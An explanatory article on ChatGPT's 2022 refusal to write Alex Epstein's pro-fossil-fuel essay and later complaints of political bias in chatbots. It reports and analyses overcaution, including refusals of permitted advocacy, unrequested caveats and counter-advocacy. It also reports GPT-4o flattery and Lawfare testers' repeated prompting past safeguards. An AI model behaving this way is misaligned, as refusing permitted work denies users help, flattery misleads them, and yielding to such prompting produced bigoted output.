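# Alex Epstein's ChatGPT fossil-fuel refusal and the first complaints of political bias in chatbots

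## What Epstein asked ChatGPT and how people reacted

In late December 2022 Alex Epstein, an American writer who campaigns for wider use of fossil fuels, asked ChatGPT to write an essay in favour of them. ChatGPT declined, and Epstein posted a screenshot on Twitter. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter that autumn, responded by warning about dishonest AI, and the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called the behaviour unintended. Epstein's complaint was among the first widely shared claims that a chatbot took sides in politics, and American conservatives cited it repeatedly over the following months.

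### ChatGPT in December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. It had over a million users in less than a week, according to AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022). ChatGPT replies to a user's typed request, or prompt, and a reply that declines the request is called a refusal. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) listed the ability to "reject inappropriate requests" among ChatGPT's features, but acknowledged that training a model to be more cautious also makes it decline questions it could answer correctly.

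ChatGPT did not always give the same reply to the same prompt. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software picks one partly at random, a procedure called sampling. The model bases each new set of probabilities on the text so far, so an early pick can determine the rest of the reply. A reply that opens with "I'm sorry" will very probably continue as a refusal, while one that opens with "Fossil fuels have" will probably become an essay. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT's answers could change with small differences in wording, or on "attempting the same prompt multiple times".

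Screenshots don't show any of this. Looney pointed out in *My Dinner with ChatGPT* that a user can easily try a dozen prompts, refresh each several times and publish only the most striking result. ChatGPT's replies also depended on the earlier part of the conversation, which a cropped image leaves out. One screenshot can prove that ChatGPT was capable of a given answer, but only repeated attempts can show how often it gave that answer.

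### The request, the refusal and Epstein's complaint

Epstein founded the Center for Industrial Progress and wrote *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels* (2014) and *Fossil Future* (2022). He argues that "human flourishing" should guide energy policy and that fossil fuels have been a major source of it. One of his reasons is that businesses need energy to make everything they produce, so cheaper and more reliable energy makes everything else cheaper and more reliable too. He made this argument to a committee of the US Congress some months after the ChatGPT episode (Epstein, 2023, *How today's global anti-fossil-fuel agenda is crippling American small businesses*).

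Epstein asked ChatGPT for a short version of that case with the prompt "Write a 10 paragraph argument for using more fossil fuels to increase human happiness". ChatGPT refused, saying it "goes against my programming to generate content that promotes the use of fossil ...". It added that fossil fuels damage the environment and contribute to climate change, with serious consequences for human health. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, reported the exchange in *Elon Musk warns there's great danger in training AI to lie*.

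Accounts differ by a day on when Epstein posted the screenshot. The blog Chicago Boyz gives Friday, 23 December, and The Post Millennial gives Saturday, which was the 24th. The difference is probably due to time zones. Twitter shows times in each reader's own time zone, so a post made late on Friday evening in California would be dated Saturday for readers farther east.

Under the word "Alarm", Epstein wrote that ChatGPT now "expressly prohibits arguments for fossil fuels", that it "used to offer them", and that it left nuclear energy out of the alternatives it suggested. He addressed the post to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and asked for the reason behind "this policy". By calling it a policy, Epstein assumed that someone at OpenAI had made a rule, but the screenshot showed only one reply.

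To back up the claim about the past, Epstein posted images of an answer ChatGPT had given him some weeks before. That answer was one-sided in the opposite direction. It claimed a lack of concrete evidence that human activity is the main cause of climate change, called the likely consequences "greatly exaggerated", and dismissed renewable energy as expensive and unreliable. The Post Millennial says ChatGPT was responding to a request for an argument for fossil fuels but does not quote the prompt. The answer's content suggests that the prompt was worded differently from the later one. An essay on fossil fuels and human happiness would naturally focus on heating, transport, medicine and food, but the quoted passages attack climate science and climate policy. The images support Epstein's claim that ChatGPT had once argued his side, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI had changed how it handled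 a particular request, since the two requests may not have matched.

Epstein compared ChatGPT with its own earlier behaviour on the same subject. Press and blog coverage of his complaint doesn't mention him comparing the refusal with persuasive essays on other subjects, although such essays were easy to get. Early that December, the left-wing magazine Current Affairs published *Let ChatGPT Convert You To Socialism*, in which ChatGPT made the case for socialism and answered the objection that it would leave people without an incentive to work. The article also reports good results for pieces on keeping abortion legal, paying reparations to the descendants of the enslaved and raising taxes on the wealthy. One of the essays argued that the right's stance on climate change endangers the planet.

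ChatGPT did write political advocacy, some of it about climate, but the magazine's experiments do not show that it wrote only for the left. ChatGPT's first poem about Lenin ended by warning readers against "the siren song of socialism's face", and the magazine's writer had to ask for a second version that praised Lenin. He judged ChatGPT equally willing to present the case for the right, except for Nazism, though he felt "its heart wasn't really in the task" when he asked for a story about a capitalist future. He ran his tests in the first days after the launch, and OpenAI updated ChatGPT in mid-December, so the tests cannot show what it would have written for a socialist on the day it refused Epstein's request.

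### Musk, Altman and Domingos

Musk, a former OpenAI board member, responded on 24 December, "There is great danger in training an AI to lie". His post spread the screenshot well beyond Epstein's own readers. The word "lie" fits the exchange only loosely, because ChatGPT had declined a task and given a reason, and Musk did not identify a false statement in the reply. The College Fix (2023), a news site that covers American universities, took him to be objecting that OpenAI had programmed the AI not to recognise what fossil fuels contribute to human happiness. If so, his complaint was about omission, and it has some force, because the refusal listed the harms of fossil fuels and none of the benefits.

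Altman replied directly to Epstein before the end of the month. His reply, reproduced by Chicago Boyz, began with the word "unintended". He wrote that OpenAI would need time and more research to get such things right, that it wanted people to get the behaviour they wanted from AI "within very wide bounds", and that he would say more in January. He thus conceded that ChatGPT should not have refused the request, but denied that anyone had decided it should. He did not explain how the refusal had come about. In another post, quoted by The College Fix, he attributed much of the supposed censorship to efforts to stop ChatGPT "making up random facts". That would explain why a chatbot declines to guess at someone's biography, but it does little to explain why ChatGPT refused Epstein's request on the grounds of environmental harm.

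On 28 December Pedro Domingos, a professor of computer science at the University of Washington, posted a screenshot of the same prompt and a refusal, commenting "ChatGPT is a woke parrot". He then told The College Fix that the original ChatGPT had been more neutral and that OpenAI had "deliberately retrained it to hew to left-wing ideology". Apart from an opening apology, the refusal he posted matches the published text of Epstein's word for word across two full sentences. Two separately generated replies can match that closely, but Domingos may have reposted Epstein's image, so his post is not reliable evidence of a second, independent refusal.

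The public record of updates counts against Domingos's charge of deliberate retraining. Between the launch and Epstein's post, OpenAI announced one change to the model, on 15 December. In the release notes, which Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate* (2023) reprinted, OpenAI told users that ChatGPT was now "less likely to refuse to answer questions". The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022) had reported the same aim on 16 December, a week before the complaint. The only retraining OpenAI had announced was therefore meant to reduce refusals. The company could have made other changes without announcing them, and an update can fail to achieve its aim on a particular subject. Still, Domingos offered no evidence of intent beyond the chatbot's behaviour, and Altman's word "unintended" fits the release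 notes better.

The Chicago Boyz blogger thought he had found such evidence in the refusal's wording. He argued that the phrase "goes against my programming" pointed to human involvement in the change and not just machine learning. But ChatGPT generated sentences about itself in the same way as any other sentence, and they were often wrong. It told the writer at Current Affairs that it was unable to tell jokes, shortly after telling him two about Saddam Hussein. The blogger's worry about ChatGPT returning a single answer was better founded. Readers can compare the links on a page of search results, but they see nothing alongside ChatGPT's answer that could correct a slant in it.

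### What others got when they asked

Over the next two months, several people put Epstein's request, or a similar one, to ChatGPT. The same blogger tried twice and described his second attempt in Chicago Boyz's *ChatGPT and Fossil Fuels*. Fox News reporters also tried twice and presented the change in results alongside other complaints of left-wing bias, such as that ChatGPT would write a poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. In Canada, the Western Standard wrote about Nick Wiebe, campaigns director of a group called Modern Miracle Network, who wanted ChatGPT to write a conference speech supporting the oil and gas industry. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's instructions to its human reviewers allowed ChatGPT to provide "an argument for using more fossil fuels", and Boucher (2023) tried out this example in *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave, Who Gets to Decide*.

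| When | Source | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple of days after Epstein's post | Chicago Boyz | Epstein's exact prompt | Essay written |
| December 2022 | Fox News | Argument for fossil fuels as a way of increasing human happiness | Ten benefits, with a caveat |
| Soon after 31 December | Chicago Boyz | Epstein's exact prompt | Refused |
| Same occasion | Chicago Boyz | The best argument someone else could make | Ten points, with a caveat |
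| Early 2023 | Fox News | Same question as in December | Refused |
| February 2023, a Thursday | Western Standard | Speech for the oil and gas industry | Refused |
| The next day | Western Standard | Speech for the oil and gas industry | Speech written |
| Mid-February 2023 | Boucher | An argument for using more fossil fuels | Arguments given, with disclaimers |

ChatGPT was not under a blanket ban on arguing for fossil fuels. Within days of Epstein's post it wrote the essay it had refused him, and another Twitter user who asked for "the case for continuing to use fossil fuels" received points about affordability and energy security. Even when ChatGPT refused the exact prompt, changing the framing was enough to get an answer. The Chicago Boyz blogger acknowledged that ChatGPT could not make such an argument and asked what the best one would be if somebody else made it. He got a numbered list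 that began with accessibility, affordability and reliability. The list was not very good, since its eighth point in favour of fossil fuels was that supplies are finite, but it showed that ChatGPT could produce the arguments. ChatGPT told Boucher it was "not within my programming" to take a position on the subject, almost the phrase that had alarmed Epstein, and then set out the arguments anyway.

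The refusals were still real, and their pattern gives the critics some support, because ChatGPT also argued for the other side. It told Fox News that the long-term consequences of climate change "far outweigh any perceived benefits" of fossil fuels, and recommended renewable energy for its jobs and its effect on public health. It advised Wiebe to give a speech in favour of clean energy. Epstein's point about nuclear power also holds up here. The alternatives that ChatGPT named to Fox News and to the Chicago Boyz blogger were wind, solar and hydropower. It did not mention nuclear energy, a low-carbon source that a reply concerned with emissions might have been expected to include.

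It is harder to say whether ChatGPT became more likely to refuse over these weeks. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Update Brings Improved Accuracy* (2023), the 9 January version was only the second update since the launch. Going by OpenAI's announcements, Epstein's refusal and the essay that the blogger obtained a couple of days later therefore both came from the 15 December version. The simplest explanation for the difference is sampling, which can produce a different answer on a second attempt without any change to the model. The blogger suspected that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were quickly altering ChatGPT's behaviour, and Wiebe, delighted with his speech, concluded that "it truly is learning". OpenAI did collect ratings, but it had said it would improve ChatGPT through periodic model updates.

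Chicago Boyz and Fox News each got an essay in December and a refusal later, but these results at most weakly suggest a trend. If two of four attempts end in refusal and their order is random, both refusals will come last one time in six. Epstein's own refusal also came before the blogger's essay, which is evidence against a clean switch from one behaviour to the other. The four attempts are also too few to give a useful estimate of how often ChatGPT refused. If the rate stayed constant, two refusals in four tries are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 93 per cent.

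More importantly, none of these people reported making the opposite request in matching words. To find out whether ChatGPT treated the two sides differently, someone would have had to ask many times for ten paragraphs on using *fewer* fossil fuels to increase human happiness, then compare how often it refused each request. The reruns show only that ChatGPT sometimes refused to write an argument for fossil fuels and sometimes wrote one.

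## Why ChatGPT refused

OpenAI never published an explanation of the fossil-fuel refusal. But its general description of how it trained ChatGPT makes it fairly easy to see how a chatbot can end up refusing a request that nobody meant to forbid.

### How training can produce an unwanted refusal

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes two main stages in ChatGPT's training. In the first, pre-training, the model learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text that included parts of the internet. In the process it picked up grammar, many facts and the usual arguments on most subjects, along with the biases in the text. After this stage alone, a model has no particular tendency to refuse. Given the opening of an essay in praise of coal, it would most likely continue the essay.

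Refusals come mainly from the second stage, fine-tuning. Reviewers rated possible answers to a range of example prompts, and OpenAI adjusted the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its standard form, developers first use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. If two answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the estimated probability that a reviewer would prefer A is

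1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If a refusal scores one point higher than an essay, for example, reviewers would prefer the refusal an estimated 73 per cent of the time. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more probable but rarely makes any one answer certain, so sampling can still produce different answers.

Reviewers could rate answers to only a tiny share of the requests users would later make. OpenAI wrote that it could not predict every input, so it gave reviewers a few broad categories and relied on the model to generalise from their ratings. It compared the process to training a dog. A dog scolded for chewing shoes may also leave its toys alone, and a model can likewise learn the wrong boundary.

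Something like this could have happened with fossil fuels. Suppose reviewers gave low ratings to false answers like the one Epstein had received some weeks earlier, in which ChatGPT denied the evidence for human-caused climate change. Many of those answers would have been responses to requests to defend fossil fuels. Unless the training examples also included accurate arguments for fossil fuels with high ratings, the reward model would have had little basis for distinguishing the false claims from the advocacy, and might have given low scores to all advocacy for fossil fuels.

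The dates fit this account. Epstein's refusal came about a week after the 15 December update, which The Decoder thought had probably used human feedback collected since the launch. Albergotti's (2023) report for the news site Semafor, *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump*, fits the account less well. Albergotti wrote that graders judged how good answers sounded, not whether they were accurate. If so, a false claim about the climate would not have lowered an answer's grade. However, Altman had said that OpenAI was trying to stop ChatGPT making up facts, so accuracy probably counted at some point in the process.

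ChatGPT may also have reused a standard refusal for a subject that its training text often linked with harm. It told Epstein that it could not produce content that "promotes the use of fossil fuels", and OpenAI's guidelines for reviewers used the same word, listing content that "promotes" hate or violence among the things ChatGPT should decline to write. The guidelines also ruled out "content attempting to influence the political process", which covers a lot of ordinary advocacy if a model applies it loosely. These are guesses, and more than one could be right.

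Other models have made similar mistakes. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), a paper on training two AI agents to work together on safety, includes a request to explain the advantages of downplaying environmental conservation. The first agent replied only that it couldn't help. The paper treats this as an over-refusal, a refusal of a request that the developer's rules would allow. The agent answered after the second agent suggested setting out different perspectives.

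A later, non-political case shows that a developer can train a model into behaviour its own rules discourage. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, although the company's published rules discouraged flattery. OpenAI attributed the change partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### A deliberate rule or an unintended effect

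Epstein, Domingos and the Chicago Boyz blogger all suspected that someone at OpenAI had decided ChatGPT should not argue for fossil fuels. Their most direct evidence was ChatGPT's statement that the request went "against my programming".

A chatbot's statement about its programming is weak evidence of why it refused. Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside the model that determine which words are probable, and it leaves no readable list of OpenAI's rules. If reviewers gave high ratings to refusals that mentioned programming, the model would often mention programming when it refused, whatever the cause. A model can accurately report an instruction that is in the text it is processing, such as a hidden message placed before the user's prompt. None of the critics produced such a message about fossil fuels.

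ChatGPT also gave different reasons at different times. When the Chicago Boyz blogger repeated Epstein's prompt, ChatGPT refused, writing that the request went against "scientific consensus and the principles of sustainability", and did not mention programming. In its reply to Fox News, it wrote that such an argument conflicted with "the principles of promoting sustainability". ChatGPT seems to have composed a new explanation each time. The blogger was right that humans had been involved, but only in the sense that human ratings had shaped nearly everything ChatGPT wrote.

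Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator whom Albergotti quoted, made a similar inference from ChatGPT's disclaimers, which seemed to him "hard coded" by engineers. He thought someone had "their thumb on the scale". RLHF can create the same impression without hard coding, because a model will keep repeating a phrase in nearly the same words if reviewers reliably reward it.

The change from ChatGPT's earlier answers is better evidence for Domingos's claim that OpenAI had retrained the model by the time he complained, and he was probably right about that. But retraining to reduce false or offensive answers could have had the same result as the political retraining he alleged.

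The evidence for the other explanation is Altman's word "unintended", though he is an interested party, and Albergotti's reporting from people who had worked at OpenAI. They told him that researchers had noticed a category of "refusals" where ChatGPT should have answered, and couldn't work out why it refused. The best-known example by then was its refusal to write a poem praising Donald Trump. Albergotti offered a possible cause similar to the one suggested above for fossil fuels. Reviewers would have marked down inflammatory answers, and because much of the internet's writing about Trump is inflammatory, the model may not have learned to distinguish the subject of Trump from the vitriol.

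Albergotti's sources were anonymous and had reason to prefer an innocent explanation. Their denial that a rule existed covered only Trump. But their account is more believable because they made the unflattering admission that they did not understand their own product.

Others got mixed results with Epstein's prompt, which shows that there was no blanket ban. But OpenAI could still have secretly instructed its reviewers to discourage arguments for fossil fuels. It applied its rules through fine-tuning, and a model follows such rules unreliably, so a secret instruction could have produced the same mixture of essays and refusals. The evidence against such an instruction is Altman's denial, Albergotti's reporting and the only written instruction on the subject to become public, which was to allow arguments for fossil fuels.

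The refusal was therefore more likely unintended, but it could still reflect bias. If reviewers notice and penalize exaggeration more readily in arguments against climate policy than in arguments for it, they will give the arguments against it more low ratings. The model may then learn to refuse that side more often, even if every reviewer is trying to apply a neutral rule. OpenAI acknowledged in February 2023 that the make-up of its reviewer workforce was a potential source of bias, and said it was working on sharing demographic information about its reviewers. The following month, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the human raters' bias was the kind that made him most nervous.

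### The reviewer guidelines

On 16 February 2023, OpenAI published a post with a three-page extract from its instructions to reviewers, titled *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*. OpenAI wrote in the post that reviewers should not favour any political group and that any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". It also admitted that ChatGPT sometimes refused when it shouldn't.

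The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reprinted the extract's section on "culture war" topics. ChatGPT should generally write an argument for a position when a user asks for one, unless the request is "inflammatory or dangerous". OpenAI reserved those words for ideas and crimes that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery and terrorism, and ChatGPT could still describe historical figures' arguments for them. OpenAI's example of an acceptable request was "an argument for using more fossil fuels", which ChatGPT should provide "without qualifiers".

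By these rules, ChatGPT should have written Epstein's essay. It is less clear whether the rules were in force when he asked. The document is dated July 2022, five months before his complaint. But in *‘I can’t answer that’*, Kopytoff (2023) reported for Fortune that OpenAI had updated the document in December, shortly after the launch, to reflect what the company had learned. ChatGPT may have broken an explicit rule in place since the summer, or OpenAI may have added the fossil-fuel example because of Epstein.

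The wording suggests that the example was added after Epstein's request. He had asked for an "argument for using more fossil fuels to increase human happiness", and the example repeats the first six words of that phrase. "Using more" is fairly unusual wording, since people who defend fossil fuels often ask only for their continued use. The guidelines also say "a user asked for" the argument, which sounds like a real incident. But Epstein posted his screenshot on 23 December, so OpenAI would have had to make the change in the last nine days of the month, which is a slightly awkward fit with "shortly after" a launch in November. A tester could also have made a similar request before the launch.

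Without a dated history of revisions, it is unclear when OpenAI wrote the general rule. OpenAI could have had the rule since July and added only the example in December. In that case, ChatGPT broke an existing rule, and the complaint led OpenAI to clarify it.

When the example was written affects how strongly the guidelines count against a deliberate ban. If it was written in July, it would nearly refute the idea. If it was written after the complaint, it shows only what OpenAI wanted from then on, although a company that had just banned such arguments would be unlikely to tell its reviewers the opposite within days. The refusals that Fox News and the Western Standard reported in early 2023 don't settle the question either, because new guidelines don't affect the model until reviewers have applied them and OpenAI has trained it on the resulting ratings.

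Boucher ran his test the day after OpenAI released the guidelines. ChatGPT opened with a disclaimer and ended its list of arguments with a warning about pollution, climate change and health, and advice to look for "alternative, sustainable sources of energy". Boucher asked what would count as qualifiers if those didn't. He also complained that OpenAI had published an old document, and said he wanted to know its methods rather than its intentions.

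The disclaimer at the start clearly comes from the same reviewer guidelines, under which ChatGPT should not side with either camp. The advice at the end is harder to excuse because it recommends one side's energy policy. However, Boucher reported only one attempt.

### From the guidelines to the Model Spec

In May 2024 OpenAI began publishing the Model Spec, a much longer document describing how its models should behave. The February 2025 version contained a rule headed "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", which the blogger Mowshowitz listed as one of the document's main provisions in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rule was still there that October. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should give a balanced answer by default but generally write from one side when a user requests it.

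One of the examples closely resembles Epstein's case. A user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. The correct reply goes straight into the argument. The other reply, which OpenAI classed as a violation, refuses on the grounds that height limits could harm ecosystems and make people more dependent on cars. ChatGPT likewise refused Epstein's request by raising environmental objections to the conclusion he wanted it to argue for.

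The 2025 rules also permit more than the reviewer guidelines, under which ChatGPT was not to argue in its own voice for ideas that had led to mass death. In one example in the October 2025 Spec, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The correct reply notes that his regime killed millions, then makes the case. OpenAI also says in the Spec that refusing to discuss a polarising subject is "itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo, which is close to what Epstein's supporters had been saying.

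The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they do not always comply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons. For example, training can inadvertently teach the wrong behaviour, or a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations. The same post gives the example of a user who asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first makes the user justify the business ethically. Like fossil fuels, tobacco is a legal product with well-documented harms.

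OpenAI revised the Spec twice more in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In October the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar", so the permission to write one-sided arguments probably survives in substance. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. One difficult case would be a request for a persuasive essay that depends on false claims about the climate, as the answer Epstein had liked in early December 2022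 did.

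## How the refusal became part of a conservative case against chatbots

Conservatives were already collecting ChatGPT's political answers when Epstein posted his screenshot. In *New AI Chatbot Covers For Biden, Says Rachel Levine Is A Woman* (2022), published a week after the launch, a writer for the conservative magazine The Federalist objected to the chatbot's replies on gender, communism and obesity. One reply was wrong. When the journalist Jordan Schachtel asked whether the 6 January protesters or Joe Biden's drone strikes had killed more children, ChatGPT answered that no Biden strike had killed any, but one in Kabul in 2021 killed seven.

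ChatGPT's refusal of Epstein's request soon became a regular item in such lists. The Daily Mail included it in an article on nine "shocking replies", and *WokeGPT?*, on the political blog Outside the Beltway, discussed that article. Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* mentioned fossil fuels in its headline and reported a rerun of Epstein's prompt. ChatGPT refused again, then said it would argue for a switch to renewable energy as the route to human happiness. Nobody had asked for that essay, and it was almost the opposite of the one requested, so in that reply, at least, ChatGPT was favouring one side and not just avoiding the subject.

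### Other episodes in early 2023

In January 2023, *ChatGPT Goes Woke*, by Nate Hochman in the conservative magazine National Review, gave the complaint its usual form by making one request for each side and comparing the replies. Hochman asked for a story "where Trump beats Joe Biden in the 2020 election". ChatGPT refused because the story would rest on false information, but it then wrote one in which Hillary Clinton defeated Trump, which hadn't happened either. It also refused to write a story about Biden being corrupt but wrote one about Trump being corrupt. In another story it wrote, voter suppression cost the Democrat Stacey Abrams the 2018 election for governor of Georgia.

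The legal blogger Patterico (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Woke?*, repeated Hochman's corruption prompts word for word, and ChatGPT refused both. It also refused to describe Trump winning in 2020 or Clinton winning in 2016. Patterico wondered whether OpenAI had changed ChatGPT because of the article, but sampling could also explain the difference, as could the wording of the election requests. Hochman's Trump prompt named the 2020 election, while the user whose Clinton test he was copying had apparently asked only for a story about a win in "a presidential election", which contradicts the historical record less directly.

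The complaint reached a much larger audience on 1 February, when a Twitter user showed ChatGPT refusing to write a poem about Trump's "positive attributes" and then praising Biden. Albergotti reported that the post had 29 million views within days. Musk called it "a serious concern". Altman replied that OpenAI was trying to make the default settings "more neutral" and to let users adjust the system to their own preferences, but that this was "harder than it sounds".

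Others got the same result. For AllSides' *Biased AI?*, an editor opened a new account on 31 January and immediately asked for both poems, so no earlier conversation could have influenced the replies. ChatGPT wrote only the one about Biden. The Daily Beast's *Fox host Laura Ingraham slams ChatGPT over Joe Biden poem* reported that some users did not have this problem, and Thapa's *I asked ChatGPT to write a poem on Narendra Modi* (2023) reported on 3 February that it had been fixed. If so, the fix was incomplete. The College Fix's *ChatGPT refuses to write poem admiring Trump, produces poem praising Biden*, published around March, reported that ChatGPT said it could not admire or criticise "any political figure", then wrote five stanzas admiring Biden less than a minute later. This difference is better evidence of unequal treatment than Hochman's examples because several people reproduced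 it.

Aaron Sibarium, a reporter at the conservative Washington Free Beacon, posted a stranger exchange on 5 February. *Elon Musk finds it 'concerning'* (Villarreal, 2023) reports that Sibarium asked whether it would be morally acceptable to say a racial slur to stop an atomic bomb from going off. ChatGPT answered that it never would be. Goforth's *People are mad ChatGPT isn't falling for their absurd hypotheticals* describes a version in which nobody would hear the slur and there was no other way to save millions of people. The Daily Dot, which published Goforth's article, got a similar answer in its own test. Musk replied "Concerning" to one of the posts about Sibarium's exchange. Cointelegraph's *Outrage that ChatGPT won't say slurs* describes a similar test in November 2023, in which the free version of ChatGPT still wouldn't say a slur to save a billion lives.

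The bomb question is weaker evidence of partisanship than the poems, because ChatGPT answered it and there was no matching question from the other side. But the answer shows how badly a model can weigh harms. If training penalises slurs heavily enough, the model may treat them as worse than anything else in the scenario.

Jokes allowed a more direct comparison. According to Awesome Capital's *Woke ChatGPT’s ‘built-in ideological bias’ could do more harm than good* (2023), a blog's copy of a January article, ChatGPT readily joked about men but called jokes about women "derogatory or demeaning". James Joyner, the professor who wrote the post at Outside the Beltway, had expected the complaints to be silly, but he also found that ChatGPT treated men and women differently, and he concluded that the inconsistency was "clearly ideologically motivated". In Guynn's USA Today article *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*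 (2023), Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, gave a less political explanation, saying that ChatGPT's training made it careful with questions about marginalised or vulnerable groups. That would account for the difference, though deciding which groups need such care is partly a political judgement. The jokes about men could also be very mild, such as one The College Fix obtained later in 2023 about a man who put his money in the freezer because he wanted "cold hard cash".

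Later in February the New York Post asked ChatGPT for a story about Hunter Biden, the president's son, in the style of the Post. ChatGPT refused to write anything "designed to be inflammatory or biased", Fox News reported, but it wrote a version in the style of CNN. The CNN version covered his drug addiction and his work for a Ukrainian energy company but left out his laptop, the subject of a well-known New York Post story. After the Post contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT answered the original prompt. The Post presented this as a piecemeal fix, but the second attempt could also have succeeded by chance.

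The Washington Times (2023) compared ChatGPT's responses to requests for draft laws. ChatGPT wrote a bill to defund the immigration enforcement agency but at first declined to write one to fund a border wall. It also wrote a bill protecting abortion rights throughout pregnancy but refused to write one banning most abortions, saying it would be unconstitutional. That objection was out of date, because the Supreme Court had overturned the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022. ChatGPT had little knowledge of events after 2021, so this refusal may have had more to do with old information than with politics. Old information does not explain its initial refusal to write the border wall bill.

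### The argument against OpenAI

Critics used these episodes to argue that ChatGPT is not neutral if it writes a poem or a bill for one side and refuses the equivalent for the other, whichever side is right. Hochman said outright that some of the claims he had tested were wrong, but he objected to the "double standard".

Conservative critics then blamed the people who made ChatGPT, but disagreed about how those people were responsible. The Federalist described Altman as "a major Democrat donor", which indicates his politics but not what he told his staff to do. Hochman suspected that OpenAI was continuing social media companies' crackdowns on misinformation. Hot Air's *MSNBC denies ChatGPT's wokeness* (2023) more plausibly attributed the bias to the people who chose the training text and, above all, to those who graded the answers. This could happen without a secret order, and OpenAI acknowledged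 the possibility.

Finally, Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, asked in Guynn's article what would happen if people looked things up with a chatbot instead of Google or Wikipedia. The Chicago Boyz blogger had also worried about a single answer replacing a page of links. Albergotti thought this danger was remote, because ChatGPT made so many mistakes that its political answers mattered about as much as a Magic 8 Ball's. But he said the worry would be understandable if chatbots became accurate enough to be people's main source of information.

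On 2 December 2022, before most of these examples existed, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen predicted that the pressure to censor AI would far exceed the pressure on social media. Over the next two days he equated AI regulation, ethics and safety with "AI censorship" and called the coming fight "World War Orwell". Chicago Boyz quoted these posts in its article on ChatGPT's refusal of Epstein's request. The posts gave no evidence about ChatGPT's answers, but a reader who accepted their predictions could see a single refused essay as the start of a much larger campaign.

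### Objections and replies

A follow-up article in National Review (2023) listed the objections to the magazine's first article, including some readers' suspicion that Hochman had faked his screenshots or manipulated ChatGPT. The independent reruns make fakery an unlikely explanation for the complaints as a whole, though Patterico's results show that a published example could depend heavily on a lucky attempt.

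Others replied that "reality has a liberal bias", or, as Nathan Robinson of Current Affairs put it, "it's not that ChatGPT is left-wing, it's that you are wrong". This argument is somewhat persuasive when a request depends on a false claim, such as that fraud decided the 2020 election. It can't explain why ChatGPT would write a poem praising one president but not another.

Epstein's prompt asked for a case that using more fossil fuels would increase human happiness. ChatGPT could have made that case without arguing against climate science, which is what the objection says a chatbot should not do. Someone can accept that burning fossil fuels warms the planet and still argue that cheap energy is worth the damage. Scientists can estimate the damage, but their estimates don't determine how much weight to give a poor family's electricity now against harm to other people later. The "scientific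 consensus" that ChatGPT cited in one of its refusals therefore answered only part of the question.

Joyner had written that it was easy to argue that fossil fuels had, on balance, contributed to human happiness. A commenter on the post replied that this was "not even close" to an argument for using more of them. The commenter was right that past benefits don't prove that further use would be beneficial, and a good essay would have to address the future harms. But that is a reason to write the essay carefully, possibly with a caveat, rather than to refuse.

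Some critics thought conservatives were wrong about the direction of the bias. Vice's *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone ‘Woke’* argued that the well-documented bias in such systems was against minorities. On 4 December 2022 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, posting as spiantado (2022), had written that OpenAI "has not come close to addressing the problem of bias" and shared examples of racist and sexist output.

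*It Was Smart for an AI* (Gaumond and Wittes, 2023), written for the legal website Lawfare, describes the pair's tests of ChatGPT's safeguards. Gaumond asked for a song called "She Was Smart for a Woman" and at first got feminist anthems. After repeated instructions to make the woman fail, ChatGPT wrote on the seventh prompt that she was "not as smart as the men". By the next morning it had gone back to empowering endings. In later tests the pair obtained material about women, Jews and the Holocaust, some of it so offensive that they chose not to print it in full.

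One of their experiments also supports the conservatives, because safeguards that failed to stop bigotry seem to have suppressed legitimate material too. Gaumond asked ChatGPT to continue a story about a German train driver in February 1942 and say who his passengers were. It suggested troops and civilians but never mentioned Jews, even after she added a crying woman who spoke the name Moshe. Gaumond and Wittes suspected that the rules against hateful content had led ChatGPT to distort history.

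OpenAI was also under pressure to make ChatGPT refuse more requests. Fortune (2023) reported in January that NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, had got ChatGPT to write propaganda in the style of Russian state media. Training ChatGPT to refuse such requests could have contributed to refusals like the one Epstein got.

Other critics doubted that neutrality was possible. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington quoted by IT World Canada, said OpenAI was discovering that it could not build one system to suit everyone. Denton agreed that no AI could be politically neutral, but thought OpenAI had "overcorrected" towards the left. His view is reasonable, since a company that cannot remove every bias can still give both sides the same kind of help.

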